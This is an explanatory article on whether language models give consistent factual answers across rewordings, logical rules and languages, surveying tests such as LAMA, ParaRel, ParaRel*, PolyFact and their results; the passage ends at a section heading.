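# Consistency of relational knowledge in language models

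## What it means for a model's factual knowledge to be consistent

A language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict which words come next or which words are missing. It also learns facts from this text, and people now routinely ask models where someone was born, who owns a company or which countries share a border. Such facts are called relational because each one links two things by a named relation. Researchers who study the consistency of relational knowledge want to know whether a model's answer stays the same when a question is reworded, and whether its answers to different questions can all be true at once. The field took shape after 2019, on models that are tiny by present standards, and most of its vocabulary comes from the older study of databases of facts.

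### Triples, graphs and rules

The unit of such a database is the triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Paris, capital of, France). Many triples together form a knowledge graph, with entities as points and relations as labelled arrows between them. Specialists still disagree about the exact definition. In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) adopt a broad one that covers any graph of data meant to gather and convey knowledge about the world. Wikidata, a prominent open knowledge graph built by volunteers, supplies the facts for several tests of language models.

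Plain triples cannot conflict by themselves. A computer that stores two birthplaces for one person has no reason to object until somebody tells it what "birthplace" means. Rules do that job. These are the ones that matter most for language models, with r, s and t standing for relations:

| Rule | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-valued (also "functional" or "N-1") | (x, r, y) and (x, r, z) imply that y and z are the same thing | city of birth |
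| Symmetric | (x, r, y) holds exactly when (y, r, x) holds | shares a border with |
| Inverse | (x, r, y) holds exactly when (y, s, x) holds | parent of, child of |
| Transitive | (x, r, y) and (y, r, z) imply (x, r, z) | part of |
| Implying | (x, r, y) implies (x, s, y) | mother of implies parent of |
| Excluding | (x, r, y) and (x, s, y) never hold together | parent of excludes child of |
| Chain | (x, r, y) and (y, s, z) imply (x, t, z) | city of birth, then country of that city, gives country of birth |

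Most of these rules only add triples. From "Ann is the mother of Tom", for example, a program can infer that Ann is his parent, which creates no contradiction. A contradiction requires a rule that forbids something, and the single-valued rule forbids less than it seems to. Hogan and colleagues explain that OWL, the standard language for writing such rules, does not assume that different names refer to different things. If a graph gives one person two cities of birth, a program that strictly applies the rule infers that they are the same city. It finds a contradiction only if the graph also states that the two cities are different.

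The survey *Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Nentidis, Akasiadis and colleagues, 2025) defines a graph as consistent if at least one possible state of affairs satisfies every triple and every rule in it. The triples and the rules can each be consistent on their own but contradict each other when combined. In classical logic, an inconsistent graph entails every statement. A language model does not reason like that, and an error about someone's birthplace does not make its answers about chemistry wrong. But if someone extracted an inconsistent graph from the model and gave it to a classical reasoner, every statement would follow from it.

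### A language model in place of a database

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) proposed querying a language model as if it were a database of facts. Its test, LAMA, takes a triple such as (Dante, born in, Florence), turns it into a sentence with a blank, "Dante was born in ___", and ranks the candidate words by the probability the model gives them. If the right word ranks first, the model counts as knowing the fact.

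The team wrote one template by hand for each of the 41 relations in its set of about 34,000 Wikidata facts. The best model was BERT-large, a 2018 network with 340 million parameters. It ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time on average, against 22% for a baseline that always gives the relation's most frequent object. BERT-large scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of" and 34.2% on many-to-one relations such as birthplace, where the baseline scored about 24%.

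Petroni and colleagues knew that another template could do better or worse. They concluded that their scores were a lower bound on what a model knows, since a clumsy wording can miss a fact that a better one would find. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this early work, reports that later studies found BERT could guess answers from superficial word cues and quirks of the test. Lucky guesses raise the score, so a score from a single wording is neither a safe lower bound nor a safe upper bound on what the model knows.

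Tests have since become stricter. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, a study of how models respond to false corrections, include a fact in their experiments only if the model answers correctly under two independent wordings. They remove randomness from the output of the small models they run themselves. Across eight such set-ups, between 1.5% and 20.9% of 1,500 questions passed. They add that passing does not show how the network represents the fact internally.

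These difficulties arise from a difference in kind between databases and language models, which *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) illustrates with GPT-3, a leading model of the time. A database either contains a triple or lacks it, and its owner can print the whole list. A language model gives some probability to every possible answer. GPT-3 gave 83% to London as Alan Turing's birthplace, which is correct. For the citizenship of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, it gave 67% to France, 26% to Canada and very little to the United States, although LeCun is a citizen of both France and the United States. Nobody can print a list of what GPT-3 contains, so any description of its knowledge depends on how it was questioned. This procedure, called elicitation, consists of the wording, the answer format, the sampling and the scoring. In this literature,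 a belief is a statement that the model asserts or accepts under a given elicitation, and the word does not imply that the model has a mind.

Someone who looks up a birthplace expects the same answer however they phrase the query, which is why Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, treat consistency as a key property of any knowledge base. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2022) include it among five abilities a model needs to qualify as one, and *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024) repeats their list. Consistency also matters for AI safety. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) describes "microscope AI", in which people train a model purely to predict some body of data, use tools for inspecting networks to check that it is not pursuing goals of its own, and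 then use the same tools to find out what it has learned. They act on that knowledge themselves instead of deploying the model. Hubinger's earlier post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) compares this to replacing Google Translate with an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in it. Olah, an interpretability researcher, doubted that such microscopes could compete with AI systems that act, and Hubinger left open how easily anyone could extract the knowledge. Both questions presuppose that the model contains stable knowledge to extract. If the results change with the extraction method, the decisions people base on them will depend partly on which method they used.

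### Four properties that come apart

In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed six years of papers and found that the field has no agreed meaning for "consistency". Four properties need separate names. Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are true. Paraphrase consistency means giving the same answer, true or not, to differently worded questions about the same fact. Logical consistency means that the answers can all be true together under the rules that link the relations. Completeness means that a source includes every fact within its scope, in particular every fact that follows from those it already gives.

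A model can be perfectly consistent across paraphrases and still be usually wrong. Elazar and colleagues included such a model as a baseline in ParaRel, their test of reworded questions. For each relation, it always returns the object that appears most often in the data, so wording cannot affect its answer. It scored 100% for consistency and 23.1% for accuracy. Such a model can also be logically inconsistent. If London is the most common city of birth in its data and the United States is the most common country of birth, it will give both answers for everyone, however the questions are worded. These answers contradict each other because London is in the United Kingdom.

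A model can also be consistent and wrong. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, but a model might answer Vienna however the question is phrased, give Austria as her country of birth, and give every other answer that follows from these. Its answers would be consistent across paraphrases, logically consistent, and complete, in that they leave out nothing that follows from them. A model that declines every question is also logically consistent, because an empty set of answers contains no contradiction. Completeness is therefore worth checking when a method cleans up a model's answers by deleting some of them. A model that accepts every statement is complete but contradicts itself everywhere.

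Accuracy is less independent than the other three, because true statements cannot contradict one another. A model that was right about everything, under every wording, would also be logically consistent, provided the rules were correct. Real scores fall short of that, and one false answer in a thousand is enough to create a contradiction. A score from a test with one template per relation guarantees even less, because a model could be right on every template and fail on every rewording.

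Accurate answers need not be identical. Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model that names Albania under one wording and Bulgaria under another is right both times. This is why Elazar and colleagues measure consistency only on single-valued relations. Databases are ordinarily accurate but incomplete. When Razniewski and colleagues looked up LeCun in Wikidata, it listed his French citizenship but not his American one. That entry was incomplete but not false, whereas GPT-3 gave a 26% probability to Canada, which is wrong.

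### Lyon and Marseille

A model is asked about an invented person called Durand. It answers "Lyon" to "In which city was Durand born?" but "Marseille" to "What is Durand's city of birth?" When asked about each city separately, it says that the city is in France.

Paraphrase consistency fails here, and so does logical consistency. The broken rule is the one that makes city of birth single-valued. Nentidis and colleagues define the explanation of an inconsistency as a minimal set of statements that clash, so that removing any one of them ends the clash. In Durand's case the set has four members:

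- (Durand, city of birth, Lyon)
- (Durand, city of birth, Marseille)
- the rule that city of birth is single-valued
- the statement that Lyon and Marseille are different places

The triples about France are not part of the contradiction. By the chain rule, either birthplace gives France as Durand's country of birth, so the answers conflict only on the city. If the model had answered "France" instead of Marseille, there would be no contradiction, because a city and the country around it are compatible birthplaces, as Elazar and colleagues point out. The formal rule has to allow for this, because treating a loose relation "born in" as single-valued while letting it take both cities and countries would imply that Lyon and France are the same place.

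The rule shows that these answers cannot all be true, but it doesn't determine which to reject. Choosing which graph to draw from them is a separate problem.

A small change to the example turns the contradiction into a gap. Suppose the model gives Lyon as Durand's birthplace under every wording and places Lyon in France, but answers "unknown" when asked for Durand's country of birth. The missing fact follows from the other two, but everything the model does produce can be true. If it had answered Belgium, the result would be a contradiction, because a person has only one country of birth. The distinction between a gap and a contradiction depends on how missing facts are treated. Under the open-world assumption, which OWL makes, a missing triple may be true or false. Under the closed-world assumption, any missing triple is false, so the gap about Durand would be a contradiction. The open-world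 assumption suits language models better, because failing to produce a fact is not the same as denying it.

Inverse relations make consistency easy to misjudge. Suppose a model names Mary as Tom's parent but, when asked for a child of Mary, names Ann. The two answers are compatible, because Mary may have two children, even though they appear to break the inverse rule. At most, they show a gap in the model's knowledge. The model would contradict itself only if it explicitly answered "no" when asked whether Tom is Mary's child.

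Random sampling can produce what looks like either failure. A model usually samples its answer from its probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely answer. Novikova and colleagues distinguish studies that reword the input from studies that repeat the same input and compare the outputs, and they warn that a high temperature can inflate inconsistency by making the model produce words it would normally avoid. If a model gives Lyon a 55% probability and Marseille 45% under both wordings, two samples will often disagree even though the wording has no effect. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness, but then a shift from 51% Lyon to 51% Marseille looks like a complete reversal. It is safer to sample each wording many times and compare the proportions. In the Durand example, assume that someone has done this, and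 that the model nearly always answers Lyon to one wording and Marseille to the other.

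## Tests that reword the same question

Failures like Durand's, where the answer is Lyon under one wording and Marseille under another, are easy to count with a set of facts that each have several wordings. Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel on such a set. Later tests of rewording mostly follow its design, and other researchers have extended it to more languages.

### How ParaRel works

The team started with LAMA's templates for 38 of its 41 relations. They added templates from an earlier, automatically generated collection, keeping only true paraphrases. They also searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and wrote some templates themselves. Two more experts reviewed the whole list, and the group dropped any template they could not agree on. That left 328 templates, with 2 to 20 per relation and an average of 8.6. As a check, the team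 showed graduate students a sample of sentence pairs. The students agreed with the intended label for 95.5% of the paraphrases and 98.3% of the pairs that deliberately differed in meaning.

The test then runs as follows:

1. Choose a fact whose relation is single-valued, such as (Homeland, originally aired on, Showtime).
2. Put the subject into every template for that relation and leave the object blank: "Homeland originally aired on ___", "Homeland premiered on ___" and so on.
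3. For each template, let the model rank only the objects that occur with this relation somewhere in the data, and record the one it ranks first.
4. Compare the recorded answers two at a time and work out the share of pairs that match.
5. Average over the facts in each relation, then over the relations.

Step 3 restricts the set of possible answers because models like BERT may complete "originally aired on ___" with "tv", which fits the sentence but doesn't name a network. Choosing from a short list is easier than answering freely, so Elazar and colleagues expected consistency to be even lower without the list.

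With n templates there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the score is the share of pairs whose answers match. Suppose a relation has four templates and the model answers A, A, A, B. Three of the six pairs match and the three that include B do not, so the score is 50%, even though three of the four templates produced the same answer. If nine templates split seven to two, 22 of the 36 pairs match, or 61%. Pairwise counting does not require a main template or knowledge of the true answer. It also allows comparisons between relations with different numbers of templates, because the score always estimates the chance that two randomly chosen templates produce the same answer.

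Another of the team's measures gives a model credit for a fact only if the model is right under every wording. This becomes harder with each added template, so a relation with 20 templates is at a disadvantage against one with two.

### What BERT's answers looked like

The 2021 results set the pattern for later ones. With LAMA's original templates, BERT-large ranked the right object first for 48.1% of facts. Petroni and colleagues' lower figure came from a test that didn't limit answers to a short list and used a somewhat different set of facts. BERT-large's score also depended on the criterion, since it was right under every wording for 29.5% of facts and under at least one for 65.7%. Its consistency was 61.1%, the highest of the seven networks tested and about what would result if seven of nine wordings gave one answer and the other two gave another.

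BERT-large was more consistent on facts it could recall. When at least one wording produced the right answer, 65.2% of pairs agreed, compared with 48.1% when none did. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024), in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, offer a likely reason. When a model has learned a fact, it puts most of its probability on one answer. When it hasn't, the probability is spread over many answers, so a small effect of wording is enough to change which one ranks first. This explanation seems incomplete, because about a third of the pairs disagreed even on facts BERT-large could recall, though a fact counted as recalled if just one of nine wordings produced the right answer, which could happen by luck.

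The averages hide large differences between relations. BERT-large scored 92% on "capital of" and 44% on "owned by". Some answers were bizarre. It correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam, but answered Madagascar when the wording was "native to" and Luxembourg when it was "-born person". It credited iCloud to Microsoft, Google and Sony under three different wordings. It credited Yahoo! Messenger to Microsoft under every wording, which is consistent but wrong, even though the question includes the name Yahoo.

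Even when two templates used the same words and grammatical structure and differed only in tense or word order, BERT-large gave different answers for about one pair in five.

More training text did not reliably improve consistency. Versions of RoBERTa, a similar network, trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion units of text scored 37%, 30%, 32% and 51% for consistency, while their accuracy rose at every step. The version trained on the least text also had far fewer parameters, so its score is not directly comparable with the others. It may have repeated a few common answers. The baseline that always gives the most common object shows that this can raise consistency without any knowledge.

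### Looking inside, and training for agreement

Elazar and colleagues also examined the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In the final layer, the activations at the position of the blank grouped by sentence template, so they did not mainly encode which fact the question was about. For example, the activations for "The capital of France is ___" were closer to those for the same sentence about Peru than to those for a different wording about France. Clustering the activations gave the same result across relations.

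The evidence suggests that this grouping by template does not explain the inconsistency. "Capital of" showed the same grouping, yet it was among the most consistent relations. In all but one of the networks, the strength of the grouping had almost no correlation with consistency. Presumably most of what the activations encode at that point concerns the sentence and does not affect which answer the model gives.

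The team then tried to train the inconsistency away in BERT-base, the smaller version of the network. For every pair of wordings they compared the two probability distributions over the candidate answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This quantity is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Since it depends on the direction of comparison, they added up both directions:

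disagreement = sum over all pairs of KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)

total loss = λ × disagreement + ordinary word-prediction loss

P and Q are the distributions under the two wordings, and λ sets how much their agreement counts. The comparison uses distributions because this training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Comparing only the top answers would have matched the test more directly, but the top answer changes in jumps.

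They trained on three relations and tested on 25 others. Consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%, and the share of facts right under every wording from 27.3% to 33.2%. The same extra training without the disagreement term raised consistency to 60.9%, so nearly half the gain came from practice on the templates. Training without the word-prediction term raised consistency to 80.8%, but accuracy fell to 16.9%. A network can become more consistent by no longer telling the questions apart, and anyone who trains for consistency has to guard against that. The retrained network did no better than the original on reworded reading-comprehension questions.

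### Model size, retrieval and clumsy wording

In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) cleaned the data and repeated the test on newer models. ParaRel had listed the SNES-CD, a games console, as both a Sony product and a Nintendo product. The "official language" relation had 280 repeated subjects among 900 entries, so it could hardly be treated as having one answer per subject. The team removed such cases and named the resulting set of 30 relations and 21,830 facts ParaRel*.

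One study compared Meta's LLaMA models with Atlas, a much smaller system that retrieves 20 passages for each question and reads them before answering. In this study, the passages came from a 2017 copy of Wikipedia.

| Model | Parameters | Consistency | Accuracy, original wording | Right under every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 340 million | 60% | 48% | 29% |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 67% | 67% | 36% |
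| LLaMA | 65 billion | 71% | 75% | 43% |
| Atlas-base, retrieval off | 330 million | 60% | 41% | 24% |
| Atlas-base | 330 million | 74% | 80% | 42% |
| Atlas-large | 880 million | 77% | 81% | 47% |

Larger LLaMA models were more consistent, but each doubling in size added only about one point. Retrieval helped more, and Atlas-base was as consistent as a model with 65 billion parameters. The comparison somewhat favors Atlas, because the passages it retrieved came from Wikipedia at about the same time as the test's facts, and because Atlas had not been trained to work without retrieval.

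In a further experiment, Hagström and colleagues gave Atlas-base the same relevant passages for every wording of a question, and consistency rose from 74% to 79%. When the passages were the same for every wording but concerned a different subject, consistency fell to 61%. The relevance of the passages evidently matters more than whether they are identical. Even with identical, relevant passages, the model gave different answers in about a fifth of the pairs, so gaps in the model's stored knowledge cannot be the only cause. Some of the inconsistency must come from how the model processes the question.

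Part of the inconsistency came from bad English. Automatic templates produce sentences such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh". In the six relations with such templates, LLaMA-65B agreed with itself in 77% of pairs when both wordings were natural, 62% when one was clumsy and 39% when both were. Clumsy wording seems to make the answers more erratic, though the results vary a great deal between relations. If it pushed the model toward a particular answer, two clumsy wordings should agree fairly often. Missing articles, as in "named after Sun", had a similar effect.

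The score also rises when the subject's name gives away the object, as in "Nokia N9 is produced by ___". For relations where this happens often, BERT-large scored 81% on the giveaway facts and 55% on the rest. A model can get the giveaway facts right every time by copying a word from the subject's name.

Hagström and colleagues suggest that future tests could filter out the most poorly worded sentences, but they also hold that a good model should give the same answer despite mildly clumsy wording. Both points seem right, for different purposes. People type clumsy questions, and a model that handles them badly is less useful. Someone who wants to know whether a model stores a fact at all should ask in good English first.

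### Consistent wrong answers

In the tests described so far, a model scores as well for consistently giving a wrong answer as for consistently giving the right one. Zheng, Lapata and Pan argue that a model used as a knowledge base should instead be consistent when it is right and inconsistent when it is wrong. They measured the two separately in 26 models, ranging from under 100 million to 70 billion parameters.

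Unlike ParaRel, this method keeps the wording of the question the same. The model first answered freely. Another model then generated plausible alternatives to that answer, and the researchers asked the question 20 more times as multiple choice, with the original answer, three of the alternatives and an "unsure" option. The consistency score is the share of those 20 rounds in which the model chose its original answer.

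The typical model was more consistent when right than when wrong. Models that were more consistent when right also tended to be more consistent when wrong, with a correlation of 0.81 when the prompt contained no worked examples. Larger models were more consistent in both cases. Zheng and colleagues also asked about things no model could have learned, such as the wedding of an invented person or the medals at a future Olympics. Larger models declined to answer these more often, but when they made up an answer, they repeated it more consistently. Tuning the models to follow instructions made no notable difference to consistency, but adding two examples of an "unsure" reply to the prompt made wrong answers less consistent.

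On ParaRel*, by contrast, scale barely affected how consistent the errors were. For facts that a LLaMA model never got right under any wording, Hagström and colleagues found consistency of 48% in the smallest model and 50% in the three larger ones. The two tests differ too much to say which is the better guide. Zheng's multiple choice shows the model its own earlier answer beside a few decoys, whereas in ParaRel* the model has to find the answer again among all the objects of the relation. Larger models may be better at picking their earlier answer from a short list without being better at giving it again when the list is long.

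One way to check a model's answer is to ask the question again in other words. Getting the same answer twice is some evidence that it is true, because models are more consistent when they are right. If Zheng and colleagues' result carries over to rewording, that evidence is weaker for larger models, because they are also more consistent in their mistakes.

### Paraphrases chosen to cause errors

ParaRel collected wordings without regard to how hard they were. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that other models get wrong. They began with about 7,000 questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered correctly. They first rewarded the paraphrasing model for rewordings that kept the meaning and differed from one another, and in a later stage only for rewordings that Qwen2.5-3B answered wrongly. A separate model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether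 each rewording kept the meaning, and those that failed this check earned no reward.

They tested eight models, counting only questions that a model had answered correctly in the original wording. These are some of the results on PopQA, a set of questions that leans toward obscure subjects:

| Model | Right on original wording | Of those, wrong on one paraphrase | Of those, wrong on at least one of five |
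|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.9% | 37.6% | 82.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.6% | 36.5% | 80.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.0% | 49.8% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5 | 69.5% | 8.3% | 17.6% |

GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 flagship, did far better than the other models, but about one in six of its correct answers became wrong under at least one of five rewordings. These figures reflect a stress test, because the instructions to the paraphrase writer suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic phrasing, which few people use in factual questions. The paraphrase writer may not need special training. On another dataset, DeepSeek-V3, given the same instructions but no such training, caused errors in Qwen2.5-7B slightly more often with a single paraphrase than the trained writer did.

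Errors in judging the paraphrases matter more for models that rarely fail. Human annotators checked a sample of paraphrases for 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. They accepted 83% of the first paraphrases, while DeepSeek-V3, the judge model, accepted 87% across the full set. The sample is small enough that the difference could be chance. But GPT-5's failure rate on one paraphrase in that dataset was only 6.2%, and a judge that is too lenient by four points could, at worst, account for most of it. However, paraphrases that the judge rejected counted as passes, which lowers the rate. For Qwen2.5-3B, which failed 48% of the time on the same data, a few bad paraphrases make little difference.

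The design also counts only answers that change from right to wrong, not those that change from wrong to right. Some of a weak model's correct answers are lucky guesses, which can become wrong when the question is reworded. A training experiment in the same paper covers both directions. Qwen3-8B answered eight paraphrases of each PopQA question. It was right on 14% of paraphrases overall, on all eight for 3.8% of questions, and on at least one for 24%. Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned it on difficult paraphrases paired with correct answers. It was then right on all eight for 8.1% of questions and on at least one for 23%. The model had become more consistent without learning new facts. Switching to blander paraphrases, written by Qwen3-8B itself, had a similar effect without any fine-tuning, and the model was right on all of them for 9.2% of questions. A consistency figure therefore means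 little without a description of who or what wrote the paraphrases.

### The leading models of late 2026

The closest large test of the strongest current models is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind project published in November. Its 544 prompts are easy for most people and come in families of four closely related tasks. The top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed on every repeated try and every related task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the five on this stricter measure, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

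Some of that drop is arithmetic, because four independent tries at 97% each would all succeed only 89% of the time. The prompts are also a selected sample, since Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it.

The exam is only partly relevant to factual recall. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, in tasks such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam. The variants may change the objects or the layout as well as the wording, so a model that passes one and fails another has not necessarily contradicted itself. The results are still relevant to recall because they show that a model can score close to 100% on single tries and still fail noticeably often when it has to be right every time. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that rewording has stopped mattering. The exam can't show how much rewording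 still matters for questions about birthplaces and capitals in the newest models.

### When disagreement is not inconsistency

All these tests treat two different answers as evidence about the model. Sometimes the fault lies in the question, the scoring or the dice.

Paraphrases are rarely exact, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge by calling them quasi-paraphrases. "Born in Paris" and "native to Paris" usually apply to the same people, but a child born there during a holiday is not a native in the ordinary sense. Two requests for the same fact can also differ in what they suggest. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts that began with a falsehood, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. The phrasing strongly affected how often a model gave the true capital from memory. In Qwen3-14B, the rate differed by 95 percentage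 points between a plain question and an incomplete sentence that began "Of course". Shifts that large appeared where the prompt contradicted the fact, so they are weak evidence about ordinary questions. They do show that a phrase with no bearing on the facts can affect which answer a model gives.

Some relations labeled single-valued have several right answers. A person can be both a diplomat and a politician, so a model that answers "diplomat" to one wording and "politician" to another has made no mistake. ParaRel sets aside seven relations that allow many answers, and on those BERT-large gave the same answer in 52.9% of paraphrase pairs. But ParaRel still counts "profession" and "worked in" as single-valued.

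Aliases and differences in level of detail cause a milder form of the same problem. A city and its country are compatible birthplaces, but ParaRel's scoring compares strings, so answering Glasgow under one wording and Scotland under another counts as a disagreement. Hagström and colleagues found overlapping answer options in 12 of the 30 relations in ParaRel*, including religion, where both Catholicism and Christianity are options. LLaMA-65B scored 67% on those relations and 74% on the others. Atlas-large showed no such gap, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct for the overlap. Yu and colleagues also scored PopQA by exact match, which risks marking a correct answer wrong because it takes an unexpected form.

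Novikova and colleagues found that researchers moved from matching words to comparing meanings over the years their review covers. Comparing meanings solves the alias problem, but it can also count contradictory answers as consistent. For example, most automatic measures rate Glasgow and Edinburgh as similar in meaning, but one person can't have been born in both. For single-valued relations such as birthplace, scoring should depend on whether the answers can be true together, and similarity is a poor substitute for that.

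Random sampling can make a model give different answers to the same prompt. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) therefore measures "sampling stability", over repeated runs of one prompt, separately from "perturbation stability", over versions that differ in irrelevant details. Sampling makes pairwise scores especially easy to misread. If a model answers Lyon 55% of the time and Marseille 45% of the time under every wording, two answers match only 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), even though rewording has no effect.

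ParaRel avoids the problem by recording only the top-ranked answer, and Yu and colleagues avoid it by switching off random sampling. With either method, the recorded answer can still change easily when two answers are almost equally likely, and neither method matches how people normally use a model.

A better design would borrow from *Measured or Real?* (2026), which tested 15 models on 2,365 easy science questions in 32 configurations. The paper divided the variation in accuracy into shares for wording, answer-option order, number of worked examples and a remainder. It also measured how well a single configuration identifies the questions that are hard for a model. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect, so a list of facts a model appears to lack based on one prompt would look quite different under another.

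For factual questions, sampling several answers to each wording provides the missing baseline, which is how often a model's answers agree when the wording stays the same. Subtracting the rate of agreement between different wordings from this baseline gives the amount of disagreement due to wording.

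## Tests that change the language or the form of the question

Two questions can differ in language or form and still ask for the same fact. Someone can ask for Durand's birthplace in Spanish, or ask the model to judge a proposed answer, as in "Was Durand born in Lyon?" Anyone who extracts facts from a model has to choose a language and a question format, so it matters whether that choice affects the facts they get.

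### From English to other languages

In an early multilingual test, *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, Fierro and Søgaard (2022) translated ParaRel's templates into 45 languages with five machine-translation systems. Native speakers of 11 languages checked half the templates in each, rejecting 16% and correcting another 20%. The researchers then computed ParaRel's pairwise score within each language for two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R. Both averaged 43% across languages, while mBERT scored 53% in English.

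mBERT's consistency was 52% in Japanese, almost the same as in English, but its accuracy was 15% in Japanese and 35% in English. Part of the Japanese consistency score came from repeating the same common wrong answer whatever the wording. Just removing the full stop at the end of each sentence raised consistency in simplified Chinese from 46% to 51%. The test compares wordings only within the same language, so a model could score 100% in every language and still give a different birthplace for the same person in each.

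Testing agreement between languages requires the same set of questions in each language. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) built such a set from 58,807 Wikidata facts in 12 languages. Each multiple-choice question has three wrong options of the same type and similar length, so guessing would score 25%. They tested OLMo-2-7B, which was trained mostly on English text, and the more multilingual Qwen-2.5-7B. OLMo answered 46.7% of questions correctly and Qwen 54.2% in the nine languages with the most training text, compared with 37.5% and 42.3% in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili.

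OLMo was right in all 12 languages on 1.7% of the facts and Qwen on 5.3%. This is a strict test for models this weak. But if success in one language were independent of success in another, Qwen would be right in all 12 on only about 0.03% of the facts, so a good deal of its knowledge is clearly shared across languages.

### Training for agreement between languages

PolyFact then trained both models in four ways. One was ordinary fine-tuning, which shows the model the right answer in each language separately. Another, DCO, makes the model's answer probabilities more similar across languages, much as Elazar and colleagues did across paraphrases. A third, CM-Align, uses the model's own English behavior as the target for other languages.

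The team's own method is a variant of GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning in which a model answers a question several times and learns from the answers that score above the group's average. A right answer earns one point, an answer outside the four options loses half a point, and answering correctly in all 12 languages earns a bonus. Each group includes answers from all 12 languages, so the model learns most from facts it gets right in some languages and wrong in others.

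The table gives changes in percentage points. Accuracy is for the nine languages with the most text. "Free recall" is accuracy on KLAR, another multilingual set of facts, where the model writes the answer without seeing options.

| Method | OLMo: accuracy | OLMo: right in all 12 | OLMo: free recall | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: right in all 12 | Qwen: free recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.7% | 1.7% | 24.6% | 54.2% | 5.3% | 47.7% |
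| Fine-tuning | +4.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 | +6.9 | +3.4 | +2.8 |
| DCO | +0.9 | +4.7 | +6.3 | +5.2 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 | +2.6 | +11.8 | +2.9 | +1.6 | +5.6 |
| GRPO variant | +2.7 | +0.2 | +8.4 | +5.2 | +2.4 | +9.4 |

DCO improved consistency the most in both models, but on Qwen none of the gain carried over to free recall. The team suspects that DCO mainly moves probability between answers the model can already reach, which helps little when there are no options to choose from. Even in the best result, Qwen answered correctly in all 12 languages for only 11.8% of facts.

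Translated text alone did not help much either. When the team first trained OLMo on 235 million tokens of parallel translations, mostly of talks, its multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, but its free recall fell by 7.5 points. Qwen did worse on both measures.

These are small models, but larger ones also fail to recall facts stored in their weights. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on Wikidata facts in 13 languages. They told each model to consider where a fact comes from, choose a language on that basis, answer in it and translate the answer back. This raised accuracy by 16 points over answering directly, compared with 12 points for going through English and 7 for reasoning in the language of the question. Much of what a model fails to answer in one language can therefore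 be retrieved through another.

### How far the answers shift

A model can know several right answers to a question but favor different ones in different languages, a change that counting right answers doesn't detect. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) asked four models each question ten times at each of two temperatures, in six languages, and compared the distributions of answers using the Jensen–Shannon distance. This distance is √(½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M)), where M is the average of distributions P and Q. With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

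The average distance ranged from 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean. By relation, it was 0.13 for capitals, 0.36 for religion, 0.40 for city of origin and 0.41 for occupation.

These figures need careful interpretation because Manev deliberately chose relations that can have several right answers, such as citizenship, so different answers need not conflict. The sets of ten samples are also small. If a model had two equally likely answers in both languages, two such sets would lie about 0.15 apart by chance alone, and with five equally likely answers the figure would be almost 0.4. Manev argues that the pattern is systematic because it appeared at both temperatures, but at any temperature chance would also produce larger distances for relations with many answers. The contrast between language pairs is better evidence, unless the models were much less certain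 in Korean.

Manev then tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would answer Bulgarian ones. On one set of subjects where the model's answers in the two languages differed, telling it to adopt the perspective of a typical person living in Bulgaria reduced the distance between its English and Bulgarian answers from 0.58 to 0.49. The same instruction with Germany reduced the distance between its English and German answers from 0.52 to 0.40. Manev concludes that the inconsistency arises at least partly because the model has both answers available and the language of the prompt affects which one it gives.

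### Names that fail to match

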